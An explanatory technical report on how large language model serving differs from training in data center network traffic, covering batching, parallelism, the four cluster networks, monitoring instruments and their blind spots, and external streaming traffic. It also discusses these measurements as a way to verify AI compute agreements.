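# What large-scale language model serving looks like on the network, and how it differs from training

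## How language models are served and where their traffic can be observed

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets the weights by running the network on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them after each batch to improve its predictions. Serving, also called inference, runs the trained network to answer requests without changing the weights. Both jobs need clusters of accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips such as Google's TPUs, because a large model does not fit into the memory of one chip. The chips therefore exchange data constantly, over links where the traffic can be measured.

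Network engineers call traffic between a cluster and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside the data center east-west. Someone measuring either kind may be able to tell serving from training, depending partly on how the software works and partly on where they measure it.

Several groups want to be able to tell training from serving. A cloud provider knows which machines a customer rents but often not what runs on them, and a provider required to report large training runs would need a way to detect them without reading the customer's code. A more ambitious use is verifying international agreements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that their rivals do the same, and they list devices that intercept network traffic among six possible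 layers of verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) address the narrower goal of confirming that a known data center generating text for users is not also carrying out a large training run. One of their proposals is to cap the bandwidth between groups of chips. They focus on treaties but note that many of the same mechanisms would suit domestic rules.

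### One request, from arrival to answer

When a user types a question into a chat application, the application sends the text to the provider over an ordinary encrypted web connection. A router inside the provider's system then picks a replica (one complete working copy of the model) to handle it. *Inside vLLM* (Gordić, 2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, processes the request from there. The engine gives the request an ID, records its arrival time, converts the text into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. Before each step of the model, a scheduler chooses which requests to include, either in order of arrival or by priority.

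The first computation on the request is prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In every layer, it also computes keys and values for each token, which are numbers it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The engine stores these in the accelerator's memory as the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of layers, and can reach several gigabytes for one long prompt to a large model.

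Then comes decode. At each step the model takes the newest token, reads the cache, produces one more token and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model, where the prompt took one. (Some engines split a long prompt over several passes, and some produce more than one token per decode step, but the basic pattern holds.)

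Prefill and decode load the hardware differently. Prefill multiplies large matrices and keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode has to read the weights and the cache again at every step, so it does little arithmetic for each byte it fetches and is limited by memory speed. *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro et al., 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, puts accelerator utilization at 90–95% in prefill and 20–40% in decode. These are typical values, not measurements of a particular system, but the direction of the gap is not in dispute.

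Decoding one request at a time leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused, so serving engines run many requests together. With continuous batching, new requests can join the running batch at any step and finished ones leave it, so no request has to wait for the slowest one in a fixed group. The model runs steps at its own pace, but the number of requests in each step rises and falls with demand, and so does the amount of data that chips exchange per step.

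As tokens are generated, the server turns them back into text and streams it to the user in small messages. Operators judge responsiveness by two delays. Time to first token runs from the arrival of the request to the first output token, and includes queueing and prefill. Inter-token latency is the gap between consecutive output tokens. According to Calabria and colleagues, interactive services typically aim to keep time to first token under 500 milliseconds and inter-token latency under 50 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A gap of 50 milliseconds is equivalent to 20 tokens a second.

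Some operators split the work between two pools of machines, an arrangement called disaggregated serving. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference layout in which the router sends the prompt to a prefill pool. The machines in that pool write the finished KV cache directly into the memory of machines in a decode pool, which generates the rest of the answer. This adds a transfer between servers to almost every request, and the transfer time counts toward the time to first token.

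### One model on many chips, and the training cycle

A replica of a small model may occupy a single accelerator. For larger models, engineers divide the replica in one or more of these ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of each layer over several accelerators. Every chip then holds only a partial result, so the group has to combine results within the layer, usually with an all-reduce (an operation that sums data from all members and gives each the total). In the common scheme that Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, analyze, this happens twice per layer, in every layer, for every decode step.
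- Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator, or group of accelerators, a consecutive run of layers. A stage passes its output, called activations, to the next stage and to no one else.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, and an all-to-all exchange (every member sends different data to every other) carries each token to the experts it needs and back.

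All three occur in training as well as in serving, so finding an all-reduce or an all-to-all on a network settles nothing by itself.

In each training step, every replica runs its own share of the data forward through the model, as in prefill. It then runs a backward pass to calculate a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which each weight should change. The replicas combine their gradients, typically by all-reduce, in a step called gradient synchronization. An optimizer then updates the weights, and the next training step begins. A large run repeats this cycle every few seconds for days or months.

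The size of the gradient exchange follows from the size of the model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, write it as

$$S_{\text{grad}} = P \, s_{\text{grad}}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $s_{\text{grad}}$ the number of bytes per gradient value. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the case of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each the gradients come to 1.34 terabytes, which a replica has to send and also receive at every step. They take ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a step, which gives roughly 270 gigabytes per second, averaged over the step and counting both directions. Real runs spread the load over many links and often over most of the step, because training software sends the first gradients while it is still computing the later ones. A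 common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, goes further and splits the weights themselves among the replicas, so that the machines also gather weights from one another during the forward pass.

Gradients do not always dominate training traffic. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) profiled a benchmark run that trained a model of 175 billion weights on 32 servers of the Japanese cluster of the same name, which has 800 GPUs. On the accelerator they looked at, pipeline transfers took 91% of the communication time and the gradient all-reduce took under 4%. Ordinary serving has no counterpart to gradient synchronization, in which training replicas repeatedly agree on new weights. One serving replica does not need another's inputs or outputs, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, so an operator can add replicas without adding any exchange among them.

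### The four networks

These jobs exchange data over more than one network. An AI data center usually has several, and four of them matter here.

The frontend network connects servers to the rest of the data center and, through its edge, to the outside world. It carries prompts, answers, administrators' logins and commands to start jobs. The storage network connects servers to file systems. In training, it carries the dataset in and checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state) out. Konishi and colleagues planned SAKURAONE's storage around runs that train a 70-billion-weight model on 32 servers and write checkpoints of several terabytes every hour. A serving replica does not need to write checkpoints, and its most visible load on the storage network is the model's weights when it starts up.

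The scale-out network connects servers or racks of accelerators over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Its transfers normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. It carries gradient synchronization between servers, KV cache transfers, and any expert-parallel or pipeline-parallel traffic that leaves a server. The scale-up network is the fastest and covers the shortest distance. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, connected the eight GPUs in one server for years and now connects 72 in a rack. Tensor parallelism normally stays within this network.

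Vendors divide traffic among networks differently. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud providers, also has four networks, but one is a slow management network, and storage shares the frontend network, where it is the main source of traffic. Heavy traffic on a frontend port in this design may therefore come from file transfers rather than users. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a different product line with a dedicated storage fabric. SAKURAONE physically separates storage traffic from traffic among GPUs, with eight 400-gigabit ports per server for the GPUs and two more for storage. An observer therefore needs to establish a cluster's wiring plan first. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a study of how inspectors might monitor data centers, nacicankaya (2026) warns that no standard layout exists and that some sites merge networks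 that others keep separate.

The plan can also give a weak hint about the cluster's purpose. Designers of training networks aim for full bandwidth between any two halves of the cluster, whereas Calabria and colleagues consider half or a quarter of that acceptable for inference. But operators can also serve models on a network built for training, and many have good reason to, so high bandwidth is little evidence of what the cluster is currently running.

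### Counters, flow records and taps

Three instruments are in general use, and they differ a great deal in what they collect.

Port counters are running totals of bytes and packets that nearly every network card and switch port keeps in hardware. Monitoring software reads the totals at intervals and divides the difference by the elapsed time to get a rate. Reading the counters takes few resources, but they don't record addresses or content. A counter on a server's port measures the traffic of whatever job is running on that server, while switch counters combine traffic from all the jobs using the switch. When Konishi and colleagues tried to check one training job against the switches in its part of the cluster, a second job on six other servers had inflated the figures. They concluded that switch totals could not be attributed to single jobs.

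Flow records also show which machines are communicating. A switch or router groups packets that share the same addresses, port numbers and protocol, and logs how many bytes each group carried and when. On the frontend network, these records list connections with their durations and the volume of data sent in each direction. On the scale-out network, they show which servers exchange data, in a pattern that depends on the operation. An all-to-all among $N$ participants produces $N(N-1)$ separate flows, while a ring all-reduce, where each member passes data to the next, links only neighbors.

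RDMA makes traffic harder to classify and record. Its Ethernet version, RoCEv2, sends all traffic to UDP destination port 4791, so the port number cannot distinguish gradients from KV caches. RDMA also bypasses the operating system's kernel, so software that logs connections on the server cannot record this traffic, and the records have to come from the switches or the network card. Native InfiniBand does not run over IP, so ordinary IP flow tools cannot monitor it.

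Packet taps copy the traffic itself and record a precise time for each packet. On optical fiber, a passive splitter diverts a fraction of the light without otherwise affecting the live link. A tap on a copper link has to regenerate the signal electronically, which adds latency and requires a chip vendor's cooperation. For one unit of 256 GPUs, nacicankaya estimates that the links to other units carry up to 205 terabits per second, far too much to store, and proposes randomly sampling about 0.01% of it, or 20 gigabits per second. Even a small sample can be informative if it is readable, because a captured piece of a gradient or a KV cache is close to unique and an inspector could compare it with the computation the operator declared.

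| Network | Port counters | Flow records | Packet taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Bytes in and out per server, with storage mixed in on some designs | Which clients or proxies connect, for how long, with how much data each way | Size and timing of every message; prompts and answers where they travel unencrypted |
| Storage | Timing and size of model loads, dataset reads and checkpoint writes | Which servers read from or write to which storage machines | Which data and which weights, if unencrypted |
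| Scale-out | Load on each server's ports | Which servers exchange data, and so the rough shape of each group | Activations, KV caches or gradients, usually in samples |
| Scale-up | Load per accelerator, from the chip's own telemetry | None in ordinary use | None without the vendor's help |

### Blind spots

All north-south traffic crosses the edge of the data center, so a device there can observe all of it. East-west traffic takes the shortest route, so a tap captures only traffic that passes through its own level of the network, including traffic on its way to higher levels, and misses traffic that stays below. The missed traffic can be most of the total. When one 64-server job on SAKURAONE reached its peak, its busiest network port carried 22.6 gigabytes per second, while NVLink inside the same server carried 502 gigabytes per second per GPU, about 22 times as much. For a second job,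 the ratio was about six.

The share of traffic hidden from the scale-out network is likely to grow as scale-up domains do. A rack of 72 GPUs can hold a whole replica of many large models, which keeps tensor and expert exchanges inside the rack, so a serving cluster may show almost no traffic on the scale-out network. Training can be hidden in the same way. nacicankaya notes that Google joins more than 9,000 TPUs in a single pod, enough for an entire frontier training run to finish without any traffic crossing a tap between pods. A lack of traffic on the scale-out network is therefore good evidence against training across the measured boundary, but it doesn't show what happens inside that boundary.

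**Encrypted content.** Encryption is currently a limited obstacle to observing this traffic. Users' connections are encrypted on the public internet, but providers often decrypt them at an outer edge site, so the traffic may reach the data center unencrypted. This also means that flow records inside the cluster may list a handful of proxies rather than thousands of users. In April 2026, nacicankaya reported that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted links within the cluster. NVIDIA was moving toward encryption, while Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators did not encrypt their interconnects. If encryption spreads to these links, observers tapping them will no longer be able to tell a gradient from an activation by reading the data.

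Encryption does not affect counters and flow records, because they never include the content. Packet sizes and timing also remain visible. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used traffic patterns alone to identify which of several serving systems had produced an encrypted answer, although its method often confused two models with different architectures.

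Averaging can hide bursts of traffic, which is easy to miss because the resulting graph looks plausible. SAKURAONE's monitoring read each network card's byte counters about once a minute, so its peak of 22.6 gigabytes per second is a one-minute average. The port's nominal capacity is 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions together. A steady flow at 23% of capacity would produce that peak, but so would full-speed bursts totalling less than 14 seconds of the minute, with no traffic in between. Konishi and colleagues say their figures may understate the true peaks, since the load that training puts on the network varies greatly between phases of each step.

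Even a 15-second sampling interval can be too long to show the bursts in training traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled at that interval during training runs on two servers and got a flat line at around 2 gigabytes per second, where they expected a series of spikes close to the full speed of the link. The hardware had counted every burst, but the monitoring software read the counters too rarely to show them. Detecting a repeating cycle takes more than two samples per cycle. A ten-second training step therefore requires a reading more often than every 5 seconds, and a 50-millisecond decode step requires one more often than every 25 milliseconds, which is far more often than data center monitoring usually samples. Readings every 15 or 60 seconds show neither cycle, only the average load on each port, how evenly the load is spread across the ports, and how it changes over hours and days.

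Even fast sampling may not reveal a rhythm in the traffic. *Visualizing Dense and MoE Models IB Communication*, a post on jingchaozhang's personal blog, reports InfiniBand counter readings taken every 10 milliseconds during two training runs. A mixture-of-experts model with steps of 1,444 milliseconds left clear gaps between its phases of communication. With a smaller dense model, whose steps took 315 milliseconds, the software overlapped communication with computation so well that the network was almost never idle.

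## Traffic between users and the cluster

A cluster that answers outside users must receive their prompts and send back text, so the frontend network is the natural place to look for signs of serving. The traffic volume is small by data center standards, and its pattern is more informative than its size.

### How answers stream back

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) traces the path of a request through a large facility. Encrypted packets enter through an edge router. A gateway behind the router decrypts them, and the request continues over the internal network to a compute unit. The answer takes the same route in reverse. The load balancer that picks a replica sits in or behind the gateway. The tap study that Cankaya published as nacicankaya instead places decryption at an outer edge site, before traffic enters the building.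 Providers differ in where they decrypt traffic, so an observer needs to know which side of the gateway they are measuring on.

A text prompt arrives as one upload, but the answer usually comes in many pieces. To show text as the model writes it, the server keeps the HTTP response open and sends a message whenever new text is ready, a technique called server-sent events. In OpenAI's widely copied format, each message is a small JSON record that repeats the response's ID, its creation time, the model's name and several other fields alongside the new text. One example in nicacankaya's study is 228 characters long and carries only the five-character token "Hello". If each message travels in its own packet, the headers for Ethernet, IP, TCP and encryption add about 90 bytes. Providers accept this overhead because bandwidth at this scale is cheap and users notice delays.

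### How much traffic serving produces

nacicankaya uses this format to estimate the external traffic of a unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs, the type that xAI installed in its Colossus 1 cluster. The throughput figures come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that one of its servers produces about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode, or takes in about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill. DeepSeek ran prefill on groups of 4 servers and decode on groups of 18. At the same ratio, the unit has 6 servers for prefill and 26 for decode. Rounding the message up to 250 bytes per token gives

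$$26 \times 14{,}800 \approx 385{,}000 \ \text{tokens/s}$$

$$385{,}000 \times 250 \ \text{bytes} \approx 96 \ \text{MB/s} \approx 0.77 \ \text{Gb/s}$$

Prompts need much less, because the client packages the whole prompt once. The six prefill servers take in about 442,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s at four bytes per token. The unit sends about 54 times as many bytes as it receives, even though it reads more tokens than it writes.

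The outgoing traffic comes to 3 megabits per second per GPU, less than a typical high-definition video stream, while the same GPU may have a 400-gigabit port on the scale-out network. For 200,000 GPUs, the estimate is about 600 gigabits per second, which two 400-gigabit links could carry.

The result is proportional to throughput, so a smaller model or faster chips would raise it. It depends even more on the assumption of one token per message. With $R$ output tokens per second, $c$ bytes of text per token, $h$ bytes of packaging per message and $k$ tokens in each message, the outgoing traffic is

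$$B = R\left(c + \frac{h}{k}\right)$$

Taking $c = 4$ and $h = 246$ reproduces nacicankaya's figure at $k = 1$. Larger values of $k$ shrink it quickly:

| Tokens per message | Bytes per token | Outgoing traffic of the 256-GPU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 96 MB/s (0.77 Gb/s) |
| 4 | 65.5 | 25 MB/s (0.20 Gb/s) |
| 10 | 28.6 | 11 MB/s (0.09 Gb/s) |
| 500 (a whole answer, not streamed) | 4.5 | 1.7 MB/s (0.014 Gb/s) |

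In the last row, the unit sends no more than it receives. Cankaya and colleagues say that a message may hold a few tokens but in practice often holds one. They chose one token per message partly because it gives an upper bound on the data their monitoring device would have to handle.

Measurements suggest that some services send less data. Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, tested popular open models and found that a prompt and its response together averaged 7,593 bytes, comparable with email and web browsing. At 250 bytes per token, that would cover only about 30 tokens, so either the answers in their test were very short or each token took fewer bytes.

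The balance between prompt and answer traffic also varies. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests made between April 2025 and April 2026 to a platform that hosts thousands of models. The requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. If clients uploaded every input token as text, the prompts would come to about 143 terabytes. The answers would come to about 630 terabytes if the platform streamed each token separately, but less than 12 terabytes if it sent each answer whole. Traffic in the two directions would be about equal if each streamed message carried roughly five tokens. The way a platform groups tokens into messages can therefore determine whether a cluster sends more data than it receives. Nixon and colleagues found that the share of calls using streaming fell over the year.

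In some workloads, users send more data than they receive, even with full streaming. At 250 bytes per output token and 4 per input token, this happens when the prompt has more than about 62 times as many tokens as the answer. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) uses a trace of Azure's coding services in which the average request has 2,556 input tokens and 23 output tokens, or about 10 kilobytes in and 6 out. A set of long-document questions in the same paper averages 105,000 tokens in and 17 out, or about 420 kilobytes in and 4 out. Its set of hard math, science and coding questions instead averages 246 tokens in and 11,600 out. Streaming an answer of that length would take 2.9 megabytes if the service shows users the model's reasoning.

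Coding agents can upload the same text many times. The University of Washington's *TraceLab* (2026) reports that agents average 8.8 cycles of model calls and tool use per user request, and that 88% of model calls respond to a tool rather than a person. In the agent traces in *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), conversations open with tens of thousands of input tokens, and later turns add only hundreds. If the client resends the whole context every time, nine calls starting from a 30,000-token prompt upload more than a megabyte for one human request. If the service stores the conversation, each later call uploads only a few kilobytes.

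Generating images can produce much more traffic than generating text. In nacicankaya's tests on H100 GPUs, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output data per GPU-hour as a language model. If that ratio refers to text without packaging, the 256-GPU unit would send about 3.7 Gb/s, five times the figure for streamed text, though image compression would reduce it. Incoming images may not travel over the user's connection. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of Alibaba's model service, explains that the server often downloads images, audio and video from web addresses in the request. Flow records would then show the cluster collecting files from unrelated websites, much as a machine gathering training data would.

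### When requests arrive

Most records of production traffic show that human demand varies with the time of day. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *BurstGPT*, logged 10.31 million requests over 213 days at a regional provider that served Azure's OpenAI models to more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic rose during working hours and on weekdays, and fell at night and on weekends. Requests through the programming interface (API), many of them probably automated, had no such cycle and came in irregular, dense bursts. Xiang and colleagues found afternoon peaks and deep early-morning lows in 3.54 billion requests to 12 models. Nixon and colleagues' platform was busiest on weekdays and in the afternoon and evening (UTC). *AI Greenferencing* (2025) analyzed a week of coding and chat requests from Azure and found a correlation above 0.994 between the number of requests in one 15-minute window and the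 number in the next.

Hourly counter readings over two weeks are enough to establish a daily cycle. A cycle suggests serving, because a training run works through its data day and night and gives frontend traffic no reason to follow office hours. The absence of a cycle is weaker evidence of training. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace that runs models on more than 4,000 machines around the world and found no pronounced daily pattern in request volume, which it attributes to the platform's global coverage. A provider with several data centers could also keep one at full load and send the peaks to the others, which would remove the cycle at that site even if all its users lived in one country.

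Requests arrive unevenly over seconds and minutes. Researchers usually measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate give a value of 1, and most of the models in Nixon and colleagues' data exceed it. Xiang and colleagues separated one model's traffic by client and found that a few large clients caused most of the bursts. In the day of traffic they analyzed, requests to a role-playing model, which people typically use by hand through a chatbot, were not bursty. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the busiest 5% of seconds accounted for about 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day.

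*TokenScale* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Azure service can be in a burst 47% of the time, with bursts lasting 2.3 seconds on average. The 47% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the paper counts any load above the one-minute running average as a burst, and a fluctuating load is often above its average nearly half the time. The duration matters more to an observer, because a two-second burst is too short to show up in ordinary counter readings. Some bursts are also large. In one of the BurstGPT traces, around 25% of requests exceeded what a system with three times the average capacity could handle.

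Incoming traffic should be more uneven than outgoing traffic. A 500-token answer takes 25 seconds to stream at 20 tokens per second, so the answers to a sudden burst of prompts leave the cluster over a much longer period than the prompts took to arrive. The servers can also run only a limited number of requests at once, which smooths the output further.

### A single session, measured from the user's side

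Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions on client machines, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. They isolated the client program's network environment to keep out browser and background traffic, and used their own unencrypted server to identify the stages of a session. A handshake sets up the connection, then the client uploads the prompt. Almost no traffic flows while the server processes the prompt, and then the response begins.

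An industry report put generative AI traffic at 74% download and 26% upload. Nguyen and colleagues divided their sessions into one-second windows and found that the download share ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the stage and the kind of content. Questions about images produced mostly upload traffic, and requests to draw images produced mostly download traffic. One human request to a coding agent led to 24 agent prompts over 15 minutes, with traffic in both directions throughout.

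For streamed text, the median gap between bursts of packets was 10 milliseconds, but the gaps varied widely, so an observer who searches for perfectly evenly spaced bursts will miss real streams. An earlier simulation model assumed one token every 100 milliseconds. Its gaps differed from the measured ones by 491% on the error measure that Nguyen and colleagues used, compared with about 4% for a model they fitted to their data. Text sent in one piece resembled an ordinary file download, and previews of unfinished images arrived at intervals similar to those of buffered video.

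The main burst timings were consistent across Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, which suggests that they come from the service rather than the user's connection. The study covers single API calls in detail but not the pauses while people type. Browser sessions were messier, with several connections open at once.

At the edge of a cluster, these sessions overlap. The 256-GPU unit in nacicankaya's example would send 385,000 messages per second, which a port counter would show as a fairly smooth flow. Separating the sessions requires flow records or a packet tap. A port counter can still help distinguish streamed tokens from bulk transfers, because dividing bytes by packets gives the average packet size. If each token travels in its own packet, outgoing packets average a few hundred bytes, while bulk transfers fill most packets to the usual limit of 1,500 bytes or more. The difference may be less clear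 if a gateway combines many users' messages on shared connections and packs them into larger packets.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal through encryption

The size of an encrypted message can reveal the length of the token inside, because the rest of the message is almost constant in size. The message's timing depends partly on how long the model took to produce that token.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* measures how much an eavesdropper can learn this way. The researchers collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and trained a classifier on packet times, sizes and directions. It identified the model with a balanced accuracy (which gives each model equal weight) of 97.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was still 92.2%. Most of the information was in bursts, or runs of consecutive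 packets in the same direction. In a separate comparison of features, burst statistics alone reached 94.2%, while total volume and direction reached 30.2%.

The traffic also partly reveals what users are doing. Using only packets from the server, a classifier identified which of six kinds of request a known model was answering, such as code generation or summarization, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. For teams of AI agents, classifiers identified the type of task among ten possibilities with about 85% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team coordinated its work. Rewording the prompts reduced model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, so this simple countermeasure gives only partial protection. Padding messages or grouping tokens could hide more, but would use more bandwidth or add delay.

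These accuracies would probably be lower at a real data center. The models were small (roughly 3 to 15 billion weights) and ran on the researchers' own hardware. The classifier always chose among models it had trained on, and each recording contained one cleanly separated exchange. The benchmark contains no training traffic, so its results don't measure how well the same features would separate serving from anything else. They do show that encryption leaves the burst structure of streamed answers intact, so an observer could look for it.

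### The external traffic of a training cluster

The network equipment maker Juniper says that user requests and the responses to them commonly dominate inference traffic. A training run can proceed without outside users, so it lacks this traffic. Its link to the outside world mainly carries administrative traffic and occasional bulk transfers of datasets and checkpoints.

Those bulk transfers can be larger than all the user traffic of a serving cluster, so high volume at the edge is poor evidence of serving. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes, as much as the 256-GPU unit would stream to users in a week, although the operator may load it before the run begins. Copying a 5-terabyte checkpoint to another site every hour would average 11 Gb/s, as much as 14 such units send out.

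The pattern of connections better distinguishes serving from training. A dataset or checkpoint moves in a few long flows of full-size packets, nearly all in one direction. Serving produces many exchanges, each with an upload, a short pause and then a response. If the outside link fails, a cluster that serves outside users runs out of work within minutes, while a training run with its data already on site can continue.

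### Where external traffic misleads

A company may run a model for its own staff, or its other products may call the model from elsewhere in the same data center. These requests never reach the edge, but they still cross the frontend ports of the serving machines, where they can be measured. Offline batch generation, which processes a stored file of prompts, shows no streaming or daily cycle. In both cases, an observer at the edge could mistake a busy serving cluster for a training cluster.

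**Gateways in another building.** The gateway may add the JSON packaging. If it does, and the serving machines send only token numbers of four bytes each, the 256-GPU unit's outgoing traffic falls from 96 MB/s to about 1.5 MB/s before network headers. As with any proxy, the flow records may then show a few long-lived connections instead of individual users. This would look much like traffic from a training site, except that small messages keep moving in both directions.

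**Other services on the same link.** Cankaya and colleagues treat 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for a link at a data center's edge, and the 256-GPU unit's 0.77 Gb/s would use less than 1% of it. Backups, websites or file storage can easily hide traffic of that size. They can also resemble it, since an ordinary website has many clients and a daily cycle too. nacicankaya describes the 0.77 Gb/s as a minimum for a unit fully occupied with inference, and allows for a hundred times as much traffic when estimating the cost of monitoring.

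Real user traffic does not show how many of the accelerators are serving. A few servers running a small, fast model can stream as many tokens as a much larger group running a big one, and an operator could also easily generate fake requests. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all external traffic so that inspectors can later check it against the declared workloads. Without such a check, an operator could put a small public service in front of a large training cluster, and the cluster would look from outside as if it were serving while most of its GPUs were training.

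## Traffic inside one copy of a dense model

Traffic between accelerators tracks the amount of work more closely than user traffic does, because chips that share a model must exchange data for every token they process. The simplest case is a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights. The amount and timing of traffic between its chips depend on how many tokens the software puts into each step and how engineers have divided the model among them.

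### What goes into one step

Continuous batching goes back to Orca, a research system from 2022 that chose the batch again before every pass through the model. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, call it iteration-level batching. In vLLM, as Gordić describes it, the loop runs like this:

1. The scheduler gives every request that is already decoding a place in the next step.
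2. It fills the remaining room with prompt tokens from the waiting queue, up to a limit on tokens per step.
3. The GPUs run one forward pass over all these tokens, joined end to end.
4. The engine adds each new token to its request, removes finished requests, frees their cache and starts again.

Serving engines of Orca's generation processed each prompt in a single pass, so a long prompt held up every request that was already decoding. Agrawal and colleagues report that Falcon-180B took about 1,150 milliseconds to process a 4,000-token prompt, compared with about 200 for a decode step with 32 requests. Their remedy, chunked prefill, cuts the prompt into pieces that fit beside the decoding requests. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide says the engine now does this by default. It suggests a limit of around 2,048 tokens per step for quick, steady output and more than 8,192 for maximum throughput.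 Older installations may behave differently. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) reports that vLLM 0.6.3 used chunking only when the configured context length exceeded 32,768 tokens. Chunking doesn't eliminate the interference, because a decode step that includes part of a prompt still takes longer than one that doesn't.

Speculative decoding changes the token count again. A drafting method that takes little compute proposes a few tokens for each request, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The engine checks the same number of drafted tokens for every request in a step (*FactorSpec*, 2026), so with three drafted tokens, each request counts as four tokens instead of one. In tests on vLLM, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Speculative Decoding*, 2026) found that the number of drafted tokens the model accepts varies with the request, the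 dataset and the position in the answer, so a step no longer yields a fixed number of tokens per user. Ma and Afzal (*Only Accepted Tokens Count*, 2026) measured the energy use of speculative decoding on H100 and H200 GPUs and found that the saving shrinks as the batch grows and can turn into a loss, which gives operators a reason to draft less when they are busy.

If $D$ requests are decoding with $k$ drafts each, and the step also carries $C$ prompt tokens, the model processes

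$$T = D(1 + k) + C$$

tokens in that step, and $T$ sets the size of nearly every message inside the replica.

### Where the all-reduces come from

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block ends in a multiplication $Y = XA$ by a large matrix $A$. Under tensor parallelism over $t$ GPUs, GPU $i$ holds some of the columns of $X$, written $X_i$, and the matching rows of $A$, written $A_i$. It can compute only $Y_i = X_i A_i$, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Y_i$. An all-reduce computes that sum at the end of each block, so each layer requires two all-reduces.

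Each pass starts with one more all-reduce. The table that turns tokens into vectors is also split across the GPUs, so only one GPU holds the entry for a given token, and the all-reduce sends that entry to the rest. With two all-reduces per layer, a model with $L$ layers therefore needs $2L + 1$ per pass. At the end, each GPU scores its own slice of the vocabulary as candidates for the next token, and a smaller operation called a gather collects the scores.

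Every all-reduce handles one vector per token. If a vector has $h$ numbers of $b$ bytes each, the message is

$$M = T\,h\,b$$

bytes long. In the standard method, the GPUs first add up one share of the message each and then distribute the finished shares. Each GPU sends $2(t-1)/t$ times $M$ in the process, or 1.5 times $M$ with four GPUs.

Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, put these pieces together for one request with $S_p$ prompt tokens and $S_d$ output tokens, where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary:

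$$V_{\text{tensor}} = (2L+1)(S_p + S_d - 1)\,h\,b\,\frac{2(t-1)}{t} + S_d\,\frac{v}{t}\,b$$

The $-1$ is there because the model never has to read its own last token. For pipeline parallelism with $p$ stages they give

$$V_{\text{pipeline}} = 2(p-1)(S_p + S_d - 1)\,h\,b$$

The number of layers has dropped out, since a stage sends its result once, however many layers it holds.

The factor of 2 in the pipeline formula agrees with Xu and colleagues' measurements. It probably arises because vLLM passes two activation tensors between stages for Llama models, the current output and a running sum of earlier outputs. Xu and colleagues attribute it to separate transfers of keys and values, but that can't be right because each stage keeps the keys and values for its own layers. In one of the models they tested, the keys and values are also 1,024 numbers wide, while the tensors they recorded are 4,096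 wide.

### One request on four GPUs

To check the formulas, Xu and colleagues served three Llama models on a supercomputer with four H100 GPUs per server. They sent vLLM one request at a time so that batching would not obscure the traffic pattern. They turned off vLLM's own all-reduce, so NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, handled it instead, and they recorded every operation with a profiler.

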